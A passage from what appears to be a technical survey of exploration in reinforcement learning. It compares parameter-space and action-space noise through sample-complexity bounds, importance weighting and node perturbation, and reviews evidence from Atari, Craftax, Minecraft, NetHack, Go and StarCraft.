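3. Compute $g = d\,\dfrac{R^+ - R^-}{2\delta}\,u$, where $d$ is the number of weights.
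4. Update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta g$.

Suppose a policy has two weights, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and the two episodes return 12 and 10. Then $g = (12, 16)$, and with $\eta = 0.01$ the weights move by $(0.12, 0.16)$, towards the better of the two policies. The calculation doesn't use the agent's individual actions or the timing of the reward.

In a space with a million dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of steepest improvement, and the slope along it is typically only about a thousandth of the steepest slope. Multiplying by $d$, the number of dimensions, makes the estimate correct on average but also multiplies the noise, so the program has to average over many directions.

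Parameter-exploring policy gradients, the method of Sehnke and colleagues, learn a distribution over weights. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, call this distribution a hyperpolicy, $\nu_\rho$, where $\rho$ holds its adjustable numbers. The agent draws $N$ sets of weights $\theta_i$, plays one episode with each, and estimates the gradient as

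$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \, \nabla_\rho \log \nu_\rho(\theta_i).$$

This is REINFORCE with whole sets of weights in the place of actions. For a Gaussian, it gives the update for each mean $\mu$ shown earlier, and it can also adjust the spread of each weight:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma + \eta\,(R - b)\,\frac{(\theta - \mu)^2 - \sigma^2}{\sigma^3}.$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, a draw of 0.9 lies two standard deviations out, so $\sigma$ grows if that episode beats the baseline $b$. A draw of 0.6 is only half a standard deviation out, so $\sigma$ shrinks if its episode beats the baseline. Here the return controls the amount of noise, whereas in DQN's noisy layers the prediction error does.

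Learning the noise level makes the theory harder. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*, prove that learning it together with the policy reaches the best *noisy* policy in on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ samples, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy sought. Their own procedure, which changes the noise during training, reaches the best noise-free policy, but its sample bound is of order $1/\epsilon^5$.

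Scoring whole policies has an advantage in long episodes. REINFORCE multiplies the return by a sum with one random term per step. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) calculates that, under simplifying assumptions, this sum makes the variance of the estimate grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps the agent takes. An agent that wastes moves therefore gets a noisier REINFORCE gradient than the task requires. The estimate from evolution strategies contains one random draw per episode, however long the episode lasts.

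### Learning from every step

With DQN or DDPG, weight noise affects only the actions the agent takes while gathering data. When the agent learns from the stored steps, it computes targets with unperturbed networks and adjusts the unperturbed weights by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects a network's output.

An episode of 1,000 steps now gives the agent 1,000 separate lessons, which is the main reason that DQN beat evolution strategies on Atari with far less data. Backpropagation also saves the agent from having to discover something the programmer already knows. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, write the gradient for a policy without noise as

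$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s_t)\; \nabla_a Q_t(s_t, a)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ (the Jacobian of the policy) describes how the weights change the action, and the program can calculate it without acting in the environment. Only $\nabla_a Q$, the effect of the action on the return, has to be learned by trial and error. It has $p$ components, one for each dimension of the action, even if the network has a billion weights. A search over weights doesn't use the Jacobian, so it has to estimate the effect of all $d$ weights on the return by trial and error.

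In tasks that last a single step, action noise therefore needs much less data. Vemula and colleagues consider an agent that predicts one number from $d$ inputs with a linear policy and is told only the size of its error. They bound the number of rounds it needs at order $d^2/\epsilon^4$ with weight noise and $1/\epsilon^4$ with action noise. They also trained a network of 21,840 weights to recognise handwritten digits, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. REINFORCE did better than augmented random search, a simple relative of evolution strategies.

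### The bounds for long episodes

For episodes of $H$ steps, Vemula and colleagues prove that the number of samples the agent needs is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\epsilon^3} \;\text{ with weight noise,} \qquad \frac{p^2H^4}{\epsilon^4} \;\text{ with action noise.}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the target accuracy, not the exploration rate in epsilon-greedy. The agent counts as finished when the squared length of the gradient averages at most $\epsilon$. A sample is one iteration of the algorithm, which uses two episodes when the noise is added to the weights and one when it is added to the actions.

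The fourth power of $H$ comes from how their action-noise algorithm works. In each episode it perturbs the action at one randomly chosen step, follows the unperturbed policy otherwise, and multiplies the result by $H$ to account for all the steps. It cannot also test the opposite perturbation, because in a random environment the agent may never see the same state again. Its error after $T$ episodes is proportional to $H\sqrt{p}\,/\,T^{1/4}$, so doubling the episode length means it needs 16 times as many episodes to reach the same error. A search over weights can always run its two opposite policies from the start of an episode. Its error falls as $(d^2/T)^{1/3}$, or faster if the environment has little randomness.

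HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, has $p = 6$ and usually $H = 1{,}000$. Its state has 17 numbers, so a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,702 weights. The table gives the formulas' values at $\epsilon = 0.1$ for this network and for one with a billion weights.

| Weights | Weight noise, $d^2/\epsilon^3$ | Action noise, $p^2H^4/\epsilon^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,702 | $3.3 \times 10^{10}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ |
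| 1 billion | $10^{21}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ |

The bound with weight noise is about 11 million times lower than with action noise for the small network, but about 2,800 times higher for the large one. The two bounds are equal at 19 million weights.

These are upper bounds with the constants left out, so both algorithms may need far fewer samples, and the ratio between their sample counts could differ greatly from the ratio between the bounds. In *Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Exploration of Sparse Parameter Space*, Zhang, Deb and Mueller (2025) trained PPO on HalfCheetah for 3 million steps, or about 3,000 episodes, and reached an average return of about 2,200. PPO is a better algorithm than the one in the theorem, but with a gap of 14 orders of magnitude, the bound is almost certainly loose.

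The constants can also contain a hidden dependence on the horizon $H$. The theorem for weight noise assumes that the total reward stays below a fixed limit regardless of episode length, and that the return changes smoothly, at a limited rate, as the weights change. In a long episode, the effect of a small weight change can compound, and then that rate grows with $H$ too.

### How many weights are too many

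*Exploration in Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2020) gives a much simpler rule, which is to prefer weight noise when $d$ is smaller than $p \times H$. For Walker2d, a simulated walker, it compares 17 with 6,000. The 17 is the number of inputs, and a linear policy with six outputs actually has 102 weights, but the conclusion is the same because 102 is still well below 6,000.

Setting the 2019 bounds equal gives a different break-even point, $d = pH^2/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The two papers disagree because they measure different things. The 2020 paper compares the size of two gradient estimates in a linear control problem with no randomness, where the agent perturbs every action in the episode. The weight-noise estimate grows with $d$ and the action-noise estimate with $pH$. The 2019 paper counts samples until convergence in a random environment, with one perturbed action per episode, and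 the slow fourth-root rate turns a factor of $H$ in the error into $H^4$ samples. For a network with a million weights, $p = 6$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the 2019 sample bound is 360 times lower for weight noise at $\epsilon = 0.1$, while the 2020 rule favours action noise by a wide margin.

Experiments support the direction of both results better than the exact numbers. On a linear control task with 100 weights and one action, the 2020 rule predicts a break-even point of 100 steps. REINFORCE was consistently ahead up to 40 steps and fell behind only at 160, where its results varied widely from run to run. In the 2019 paper, linear policies learned Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot) and HalfCheetah better with action noise in short episodes and with weight noise in longer ones, up to 200 steps.

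Montenegro and colleagues' 2024 paper removes one of the doubts about the constants, because it writes out how they depend on the horizon. It uses the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$, and $\epsilon$ now measures how far the return falls short of the best. With $H$ for the effective horizon, and the noise level held fixed, the bounds are of order

$$\frac{\alpha^4 d^2H^4}{\sigma^4\epsilon^3} \;\text{ with weight noise,} \qquad \frac{\alpha^4 p^2H^5}{\sigma^4\epsilon^3} \;\text{ with action noise,}$$

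where $\alpha$ depends on the task. So weight noise is not free of the horizon after all. It saves one factor of $H$, not four. If the task and the policy are also smooth in a stronger sense, the factors become $d\,H^5/\sigma^2$ and $p\,H^6/\sigma^2$. The table gives the break-even point in each case, assuming that the same $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ apply on both sides.

| Result | Break-even number of weights | With $p = 6$ and $H = 1{,}000$ |
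|---|---|---|
| Vemula and colleagues, 2019 | $pH^2/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 19 million at $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
| Vemula and colleagues, 2020 | $pH$ | 6,000 |
| Montenegro and colleagues, 2024 | $p\sqrt{H}$ | 190 |
| Montenegro and colleagues, 2024, smoother tasks | $pH$ | 6,000 |

According to all four sources, weight noise becomes less favorable as the number of weights grows, and action noise becomes less favorable as episodes get longer or actions have more dimensions. This comparison is only qualitative.

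The 2024 paper also ran both methods with linear policies, for 2,000 updates of 100 episodes each. Weight noise found the better policy on Swimmer (16 weights, 2 action dimensions, 200 steps). Action noise found the better policy on Hopper (33 weights, 3 dimensions, 100 steps) and HalfCheetah (102 weights, 6 dimensions, 100 steps). The $pH$ rule gives break-even points of 400, 300 and 600 weights, so it wrongly predicts that weight noise does better on all three tasks. With the episode length as the horizon, $p\sqrt{H}$ gives 28, 30 and 60, which matches all three results. However, three tasks with five runs each are too few to establish a formula, and Hopper's 33 weights are very close to its break-even point of 30.

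In these runs, Montenegro and colleagues also switched the noise off after training, as developers usually do, and tested the resulting policy. More noise widened the gap between the policy in training and the one without noise, but the best variance among 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 was always 1 or 10.

### What the bounds leave out

None of these bounds measures how hard it is to find a reward. In the corridor with the prize 10 cells to the right, suppose the agent has one weight $w$ that sets the probability of stepping right in every cell. At $w = 0$ that probability is 1/2, and the agent reaches the prize in 1 of 1,024 episodes on average. The slope of the return with respect to $w$ is then about 0.005, and its square is 0.000024. An agent that has learned nothing therefore already meets the 2019 criterion for $\epsilon = 0.001$, because the slope is small on a plateau as well as at a peak.

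The 2024 bounds exclude plateaus by assumption. They require that at every setting of the weights

$$J^* - J(\theta) \le \alpha \,\|\nabla J(\theta)\| + \beta,$$

so a policy far from the best return $J^*$ must have a steep gradient, apart from a tolerance $\beta$. With $\beta = 0$, the coin-tossing agent in the corridor needs an $\alpha$ of at least 205. With the prize 20 cells away and 20 steps to reach it, $\alpha$ must be at least 105,000, and the bound contains its fourth power.

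Weight noise changes this constant a great deal. Suppose the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to $w$ once per episode and steps right throughout if the result is positive. At $w = 0$ it succeeds half the time and the slope is 0.4, so an $\alpha$ of 1.25 is enough at any distance. In this corridor, following one policy for a whole episode therefore helps mostly by changing $\alpha$, which the usual comparison treats as equal for both methods. The benefit disappears with swapped buttons.

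### Learning from another policy's episodes

Policy-gradient methods can reuse old episodes only if they correct for the change in the policy since then. The correction is an importance weight. If policy $\pi_b$ produced the episode and the agent is now training $\pi$, the weight is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The environment's transition probabilities cancel out of the importance weight, so the weight depends only on how likely each action is under the new policy relative to the old one. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, if each action is 1% more likely under the new policy, and about 1 in 23,000 if each is 1% less likely.

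The method still fails when some ratios are above 1 and others below, as is usual. Suppose the action is a single Gaussian number, and the new policy's mean differs from the old one's by a tenth of a standard deviation at every step. After 1,000 steps the average weight is still exactly 1, but the typical weight is 0.007 and the variance is about 22,000. A few episodes have nearly all the total weight, and by the usual rule of thumb 22,000 old episodes are worth about one new one.

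Weight noise has the same difficulty. When the agent draws its weights from a hyperpolicy, the importance weight is the ratio of the new and old distributions over weights. This ratio does not depend on the steps of the episode, but it is a product over the $d$ weights. If the means of 1,000 weights each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, the variance of the ratio is again 22,000.

If an agent explores with a perturbed policy but trains the unperturbed one, even fresh data is mismatched, because a different policy chose the actions. DQN needs no importance weights, because its target doesn't depend on which policy chose the action. PPO uses a one-step ratio, the action's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. Its objective removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO, which developers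 use to train language models, limits the ratio in a similar way. A one-step ratio corrects for the choice of action but not for the chance of reaching the state, so it is reliable only while the trained policy stays close to the one that collected the data.

Truncation, or capping large weights, reduces variance but adds bias. If a program caps weights at 100, an episode with a true weight of 21,000 counts for about 0.5% of what it should. The capped episodes are those that the new policy produces often and the old one rarely, so the estimate is biased towards the old policy's behaviour.

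Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, use a softer cap and prove that the gain can outweigh the bias. They replace $w$ with

$$\frac{1}{(1-\lambda)/w + \lambda},$$

which can never exceed $1/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ a weight of 21,000 becomes 99.5, while a weight of 2 becomes 1.98. They choose $\lambda$ so that it shrinks as the stock of old episodes grows. With this correction, an agent that reuses all its past episodes needs a number of new ones of order $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for an agent that uses each episode once. In their experiments, reusing only some of the past episodes was enough to beat methods that reuse old gradients.

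They also deal with a less obvious bias, which remains even if every importance weight is exact. The old episodes helped determine the new policy, so if the agent got lucky with an action and moved towards it, the same lucky episode makes the new policy look better than it is.

The proof assumes that the variance of the importance weights stays below a fixed constant for any two policies the agent might compare, and the bound grows with that constant. In the Gaussian example, the constant would have to be about 22,000 at 1,000 steps and about 490 million at 2,000 steps. The faster rate is an improvement for short episodes or slowly changing policies, but the bound can still depend on the horizon through the constant.

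### Searching over weights between gradient steps

A designer can also leave the learning to gradients and use weight changes only to pick the next starting point. ExploRLer, the method in Zhang and colleagues' paper, does this with PPO and TRPO. Every 10 training iterations, it places new candidates in the gaps around the 10 latest versions of the policy in weight space. It pushes a candidate away from versions that are too close and pulls it back if it moves too far away. It then plays three episodes with each of 20 candidates and continues training from the one with the highest average return.

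The motive is that PPO estimates its gradient poorly. Zhang and colleagues cite Ilyas and co-authors, who found that gradients estimated from the usual few thousand steps are nearly at right angles to the true gradient. Training therefore often passes near better policies without reaching them.

The gains from ExploRLer were uneven. On Hopper, PPO's best average return rose from 2,234 to 3,318, and the standard deviation across four runs fell from 935 to 83. On HalfCheetah it rose from 2,237 to 2,262, a gain far smaller than the variation between runs. ExploRLer outperformed the other correction methods on every simulated robot except Humanoid, where a method that uses evolution strategies to correct each gradient step did best. It barely improved soft actor-critic, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how closely that algorithm's policy is tied to its value networks.

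The comparison gives both methods the same number of gradient updates but not the same number of environment steps. PPO collected 512 steps per iteration on these robots, and the search adds an average of six full episodes per iteration. On HalfCheetah, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the search uses about 12 times as many steps as the training does. With the search, an iteration took 48.5 seconds instead of 2.5. Running the candidates in parallel would shorten the time but not reduce the number of steps, so the method suits fast simulators much better than physical robots.

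### Noise inside the network

Another method, node perturbation, adds noise to a network's activations, the numbers that its units pass on while it processes an input. *An Educated Guess* (2026) contrasts this method with weight perturbation. Node perturbation uses the local Jacobian to turn a successful change in activations into a change in weights, so it exploits known structure much as action noise does in the analysis by Vemula and colleagues.

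*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses node perturbation to pretrain language models to predict the next token of a text. It adds independent noise to the activations at every token, scores each perturbation by how much it lowers the prediction error, and averages the perturbations, weighted by these scores. This average estimates the gradient without backpropagation. Each token acts as a separate trial, so one pass over a million tokens tests a million perturbations.

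A search over weights has to evaluate each perturbed network separately. EGGROLL, the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduces the computation by building each perturbation from small matrices, which makes training a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights. Even so, Dahal and colleagues estimate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient than a version of EGGROLL for language models, at a million tokens or more. They extrapolated this estimate because EGGROLL would need impractically many trials to match Dust directly.

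How Dust compares with backpropagation depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a weight update. In Q Labs' *Noise* (2026), a public contest for training methods of this kind, Dust matches backpropagation with plain gradient descent but trails it with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Dust also needs substantially more computation to come close. Its results are evidence against reading the $d^2$ in the bounds too literally, because a model with 243 million weights did better than one 120 times smaller for most of the trial counts tested.

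Dust's advantage depends on dense feedback. In pretraining, every token has its own prediction error, which measures how well the perturbation at that position worked. If a language model received only a single score for a 1,000-token answer, all 1,000 perturbations would share that score, and it would take many more answers to determine which ones had helped.

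## Evidence from games with long-term consequences

A game may give a single result for thousands of moves, whereas a language model in pretraining gets a score for every token. Games can also have moves that the player cannot take back and opponents who learn. Researchers have compared exploration methods on games for more than a decade, and the results depend heavily on which of these difficulties a game has.

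### Four ways a game can be hard to explore

A reward that arrives late can still be easy to find. In Go the result comes only after the last move, but one player always wins, so a program that plays against a copy of itself wins half of its games from the start. It is hard, though, to work out which of some 200 moves mattered. A result is easier to trace to one changed decision than to a hundred, so methods that draw few random numbers per game have an advantage when rewards come late.

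In NetHack, a dungeon game, death is permanent, so the player has to start over. As the earlier survival calculations showed, adding noise to every action works poorly in games with such irreversible consequences. Methods whose randomness shrinks where the agent has data, such as posterior sampling, suit these games better.

Some plans earn reward only if the agent finishes them. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) gives an example from an Atari game in which a submarine has to surface and then dive again. The agent never did this when it explored with epsilon-greedy at about $\epsilon = 0.05$. If surfacing takes ten upward moves in a row and the greedy policy stays down to shoot, all ten moves must come from random exploration. Six of the 18 joystick actions move the submarine up, so a random upward move has a 1 in 60 chance at each step, and ten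 in a row happen about once in 600 quadrillion attempts. An agent that picked one action at random and held it for ten steps would surface in a third of its attempts.

The dice game Yahtzee gives a 35-point bonus, earned over several turns, for scoring at least 63 in the upper half of the scorecard, which takes about three dice of each number. Suppose a player rolls four sixes and a two. Entering them as four of a kind gives 26 points, while entering them as sixes gives 24 but puts the player 6 points ahead of the pace for the bonus. In *Yahtzee*, Pape (2026) trained agents on full games with several policy-gradient methods. The best agent had a median score of 241.78 over 100,000 games, compared with an average of 254.59 for optimal play. All the agents chose four of a kind too often. The best agent earned the bonus in only 24.9% of games, but that is often enough to show that finding the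 bonus was not the whole problem. Pape blames both exploration and the difficulty of crediting an early choice for points that arrive many turns later.

Against an opponent who adapts, the agent has to stay unpredictable as well as explore. If it follows one policy for a long time, the opponent can learn to predict it, which is a reason to randomise each decision afresh. But the need to finish plans that take many steps is a reason to keep to one policy. Strategy games such as StarCraft contain both difficulties.

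### Sixty Atari games

Atari games mix the first three difficulties in different proportions, so a result on one game is weak evidence about the others. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough comparison. It extends their earlier, smaller study to 60 games, with the same agent and, except in a test of more data, the same 200 million frames. Each method had five runs per game, and at each step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action.

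They tested four exploration bonuses, each of which adds a reward for novelty to the game's own:

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta\, r_{\text{novelty}}.$$

Two of the bonuses, CTS and PixelCNN, use pseudo-counts. A model of the screens seen so far estimates the number of times $\hat N$ that the agent has been in a similar state, and the bonus is $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, which falls from 1 at the first visit to 0.1 at the hundredth. CTS and PixelCNN differ in the model they use to estimate $\hat N$. The other two bonuses, random network distillation and the intrinsic curiosity module, reward the agent for prediction errors. In the intrinsic curiosity module, these are errors in predicting outcomes.

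| Games | Bonuses compared with epsilon-greedy | Noisy layers compared with epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Three of the four reach about 5,000 points, far ahead | No comparable gain |
| Six other games with rare rewards | No visible difference, and epsilon-greedy clearly ahead on Gravitar | No visible difference |
| Five games often used for tuning, four of them easy | Never consistently better, and CTS worse on all but Seaquest | The most consistent improvement |
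| All 60 games | Gains on a few games, with losses of similar size on others | The only clear improvement |

The methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on the other games. Tuning might have explained this, since researchers usually choose a bonus's settings on that one game, so Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned CTS and random network distillation again on five easier games. CTS's advantage on Seaquest rose from 120% to 140%, but neither method improved on easy games outside the tuning set. Training for a billion frames also did not help any of the methods on the hard games.

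The comparison is between bonuses, not complete published agents. In the earlier study, Ali Taïga and colleagues used only the bonus from random network distillation and left out other techniques that were critical to its original score. They also kept epsilon-greedy running alongside each bonus, so the table measures the effect of adding novelty rewards to action noise.

The last column matters most for choosing between action noise and weight noise. Noisy layers did better than action noise on the average game but helped little on the game that needs long plans. If their advantage came from commitment, one would expect the reverse. The result fits the earlier point that a DQN agent with noisy layers redraws its noise too often to commit to anything.

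Six of the seven "hard" games stopped separating the methods because researchers had called them hard when DQN failed on them with epsilon-greedy, and Rainbow learns much more from the same data. Rainbow carries rewards back three steps at a time and more often replays the steps it predicted worst, so it needs to find a rare reward fewer times to learn from it.

The ablation in *Rainbow* supports the same conclusion. On 57 games, the full agent matched DQN's best median score after 7 million frames and passed every earlier agent within 44 million. It used noisy layers and acted with $\epsilon = 0$. The version without noisy layers lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.01 in the first 250,000 frames, 16 times faster than DQN does. Replacing the noisy layers with this schedule lowered the median score less than removing either the multi-step updates or the prioritised replay.

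### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

In Montezuma's Revenge the player climbs through a pyramid full of traps and has to carry keys to doors several rooms away. In Pitfall the treasures are far apart, the rooms look much alike, and the player loses points for touching a rolling barrel. The best recent scores come from a method that doesn't train a policy while it explores.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, argue that learning a policy is a wasteful way to reach new places, because the novelty reward keeps changing while the agent learns to chase it. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), runs many copies of the game and relies on saving and restoring the game's state:

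1. Each copy picks one random action and holds it for a segment of between 3 and 20 steps. At each step there is a 20% chance that it plays a random action instead.
2. The program looks for a winner among the copies that are still alive. The winner is the copy with the highest score or, if scores are tied, the one whose screen a prediction network gets most wrong.
3. Copies that lost a life restart from the winner's state. If all of them died, the program sends each one back to a randomly chosen earlier state on its own path.
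4. After several rounds the program moves the whole group to the winner's state. Several groups run in parallel, and a group that trails on score jumps to the best state found by any of them.

An example with ten trapdoors in a row shows why the restarts help. Suppose a random segment gets past each trapdoor with probability 1/2 and otherwise kills the player. A player who starts from the beginning after every death needs 1,024 attempts on average, or about 2,000 segments. With 32 copies and restarts from a survivor, the group needs 320 segments. It gets stuck only if all 32 copies die at the same trapdoor, and the chance of this happening anywhere in the row is about 1 in 400 million. With 20 trapdoors, the single player needs about 2 million segments and the group needs 640.

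Commitment solves the same problem differently. A committed agent must get all ten trapdoors right in one episode, so its choices must work together. Restoring the game preserves progress past the nine trapdoors already passed, so random choices only need to work together for one segment at a time.

GowU does use persistence within a segment. With 18 actions, a copy walks right for all of a ten-step segment about once in 146 tries, compared with once in 3.6 trillion if it drew a new action at every step. None of the four ablation findings that Mhammedi and Cohan highlight concerns persistence, so how much it contributes to the gain is unknown. They did find that exploration failed when they removed the novelty measure from the choice of winner.

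The table gives average scores. GowU ran 100 times per game, with up to 400 million frames per run on Montezuma's Revenge and 600 million on the other two.

| Game | GowU, best path found | Policy trained on GowU's paths | Go-Explore | Best bonus method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 98,249 | 196,312 | 43,791 | about 14,500 |
| Pitfall | 54,440 | 101,972 | 6,945 | about 16,200 |
| Venture | 5,012 | 6,436 | 2,281 | 2,583 |

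Go-Explore, an earlier method, also returns to saved states, but it groups them into cells using a hand-designed simplification of the screen. The table shows scores for the version without built-in knowledge of each game. A 2019 version with such knowledge reached about 400,000 on Montezuma's Revenge, so GowU's score is a record only among methods without it. The bonus methods' scores all come from their own papers.

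The first phase finds a path through saved states rather than a policy, and replaying the recorded moves soon fails when the game randomly repeats the previous action. The second phase therefore trains a policy with PPO, starting near the end of a path and moving the start backwards as the agent masters each stretch. This training takes far more computation than the exploration. Each final policy learned from ten paths, each found in a separate run, so exploration took a total of 4 billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge and 6 billion on Pitfall. By comparison, random network distillation's original result took 1.97 billion frames in all.

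Mhammedi and Cohan also help GowU by treating the loss of one life as failure, switching off Pitfall's timer while exploring, and blocking a bug they had discovered in Montezuma's Revenge. But GowU benefits most from saving and restoring the game's state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a physical robot or a live opponent. So results on these two games show how much it helps to return to earlier states, and they are no longer good evidence that agents need cleverer noise.

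### Craftax and plain PPO

Craftax has the same long chains of prerequisites, but without the long stretches between rewards. It is a dungeon game inspired by NetHack, with 67 achievements such as making a pickaxe, learning a spell or beating the final boss. Each achievement gives a reward the first time the agent unlocks it in an episode, and an episode can last 100,000 steps. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced Craftax together with Craftax-Classic, an easier game they had rewritten to run up to 250 times faster. PPO reached 90% of the maximum return on Craftax-Classic with a billion steps, which took less than an hour. The methods they tried on Craftax, including exploration bonuses, made little progress.

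In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (September 2026), Cornelisse trained an agent from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps. The agent earned a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum, and reached the sixth dungeon level. Its network has 14 million weights and includes an LSTM, which carries information forward from earlier steps so the agent can remember things that have left the screen.

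PPO samples each action from its current policy, so its basic form of exploration is action noise. To measure how far this gets an untrained agent, Cornelisse ran a network with random weights for 1,000 episodes of at most 10,000 steps. It unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once. It easily woke up and made a wooden pickaxe, but it placed a stone in 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. A person would rarely see these last two events, but a simulator can run a billion steps, which contain at least 100,000 such episodes and so about 400 visits to the dungeon.

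The other 53 achievements never happened by chance. They depend on whether each new skill brings the next achievement within range, which Cornelisse calls reachability. Suppose an untrained agent makes a wooden pickaxe in half its episodes and a stone one in almost none. Once training has made the wooden pickaxe reliable, the agent spends far more time near stone with the right tool, and random actions will sometimes lead it to make a stone pickaxe. Craftax thus resembles the grid world in the section on epsilon-greedy that has small rewards along the shortest path.

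We can't tell from the score alone how much memory, data and exploration each contributed. PPO programs usually include an entropy bonus, and Nishimori and colleagues found a tuned one hard to beat on this game, but Cornelisse's main result does not compare different ways of exploring. It shows that an on-policy method can train an agent from scratch to get most of the way through a very long game, given 20 billion steps and a reward for each stage. PPO is unlikely to do the same on Pitfall, where the early rewards are missing.

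### Agents that already know the game

Some striking recent results in long games come from agents that do very little exploring of this kind. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, told four language-model agents in a newly generated world to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. To do this, a player has to make tools, build a portal to a second dimension, collect two rare materials, find an underground stronghold and destroy ten crystals. The agents succeeded in 27 hours and 14 minutes.

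The agents acted by writing programs, 2,783 in all, or one per player about every two minutes. A program is a policy that the agent chooses once and then follows for a while, and it can check the state of the world as it runs. The agent then reads what went wrong and writes another. The variation comes from the model's choice of what to try next, not from perturbing its weights. Mistakes were only mildly irreversible, because players who die in Minecraft come back. Players died 605 times and recovered items for one another. The team reached the dragon's dimension after 13 and a half hours and took about as long again to finish the fight.

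*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. The model wrote its own interface to the game, including helper programs for tedious jobs and a way to send several actions together without blindly holding down a key. It kept notes in files and could consult the game's source code.

Both agents began with a great deal of human writing about these games, and Astra also had the rules, so neither result tests exploration from scratch. The results do show that prior knowledge can replace some exploration. A random agent has to discover that blaze rods matter, whereas a model that has read a guide only has to collect them.

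### Random openings in Go and chess

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) lists planning, adaptive sampling, deep reinforcement learning and self-play as the techniques behind such programs. AlphaGo Zero (2017) and its more general successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, learned only by playing themselves, without the human games that AlphaGo had started from.

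Before each move, these programs search. They play out several hundred or more continuations in their heads, guided by a network, and count how often the search chose each first move. During training, the program then plays move $a$ with probability

$$\frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}},$$

where $N(a)$ is the count and $\tau$ is a temperature. For the first 30 moves $\tau$ is 1. If the counts for three moves are 600, 150 and 50, the program plays them 75%, 19% and 6% of the time. After that $\tau$ is close to zero, and the program nearly always plays the move with the highest count.

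Each random draw here is used for only one move, yet the game has the structure of a committed episode. The early moves lead to one of a vast number of positions. If the counts split as in the example at every move, two games have about a 1 in 4 million chance of sharing the same first 30 moves. The stones then stay where they are, so the position plays the same role as the single random draw $z$ in the earlier section. Both players try to play as well as they can from there.

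Switching off the randomness after the opening keeps a game's result informative. Suppose each random move has a 2% chance of being a decisive blunder. After 30 random moves, 55% of games are still free of blunders, and their results give some evidence about the opening. If the players kept choosing at random for 200 moves, fewer than 2% of games would be free of blunders, and the winner would mostly depend on who blundered last.

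The program adds a second source of randomness inside the search. At every move, it mixes random numbers into the network's probabilities for the first move of the search, with a weight of a quarter. This can raise a move's probability from 0.1% to 5%, enough for the search to explore it. If the continuations go badly, the search abandons the move before the program plays it, so irreversible mistakes do little harm when an agent can make them in simulation.

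These programs show that early action noise is enough to reach superhuman play in games where the agent has a perfect simulator and an opponent of equal strength. The opponent matters a good deal because, as Mhammedi and Cohan point out, self-play keeps new strategies within reach of the current policy, so the agent never faces a long stretch without reward, as it would in Pitfall. The papers did not compare this schedule with weight noise, and much of the programs' strength came from search and computing power. AlphaZero used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games.

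### A sampled strategy in StarCraft

StarCraft II is much harder to explore by varying single moves. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, they see only part of the map, and a strategy such as an early attack depends on constructing the right things in the right order for several minutes. In DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, the network therefore takes a strategy as an additional input:

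$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t, z).$$

Here $z$ summarises what a human player did in a recorded game, including the first 20 buildings and units in the order they appeared. The agent picks a $z$ before the game and keeps it to the end. During reinforcement learning the agent gets extra reward for following $z$, and in some games it plays without a $z$ and chooses freely.

Suppose an opening consists of 20 items and an agent without $z$ has a 50% chance of picking the right one at each stage. It completes the opening about once in a million games. If the strategy input raises that chance to 95%, the agent completes the opening in 36% of games. It still samples its actions and looks at the map before each one, so it can abandon the opening when an enemy army turns up. AlphaStar and Gupta and colleagues' MAESN both give the network a randomly drawn input that selects a whole plan. MAESN learned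 its plans from related tasks, while AlphaStar took them from people.

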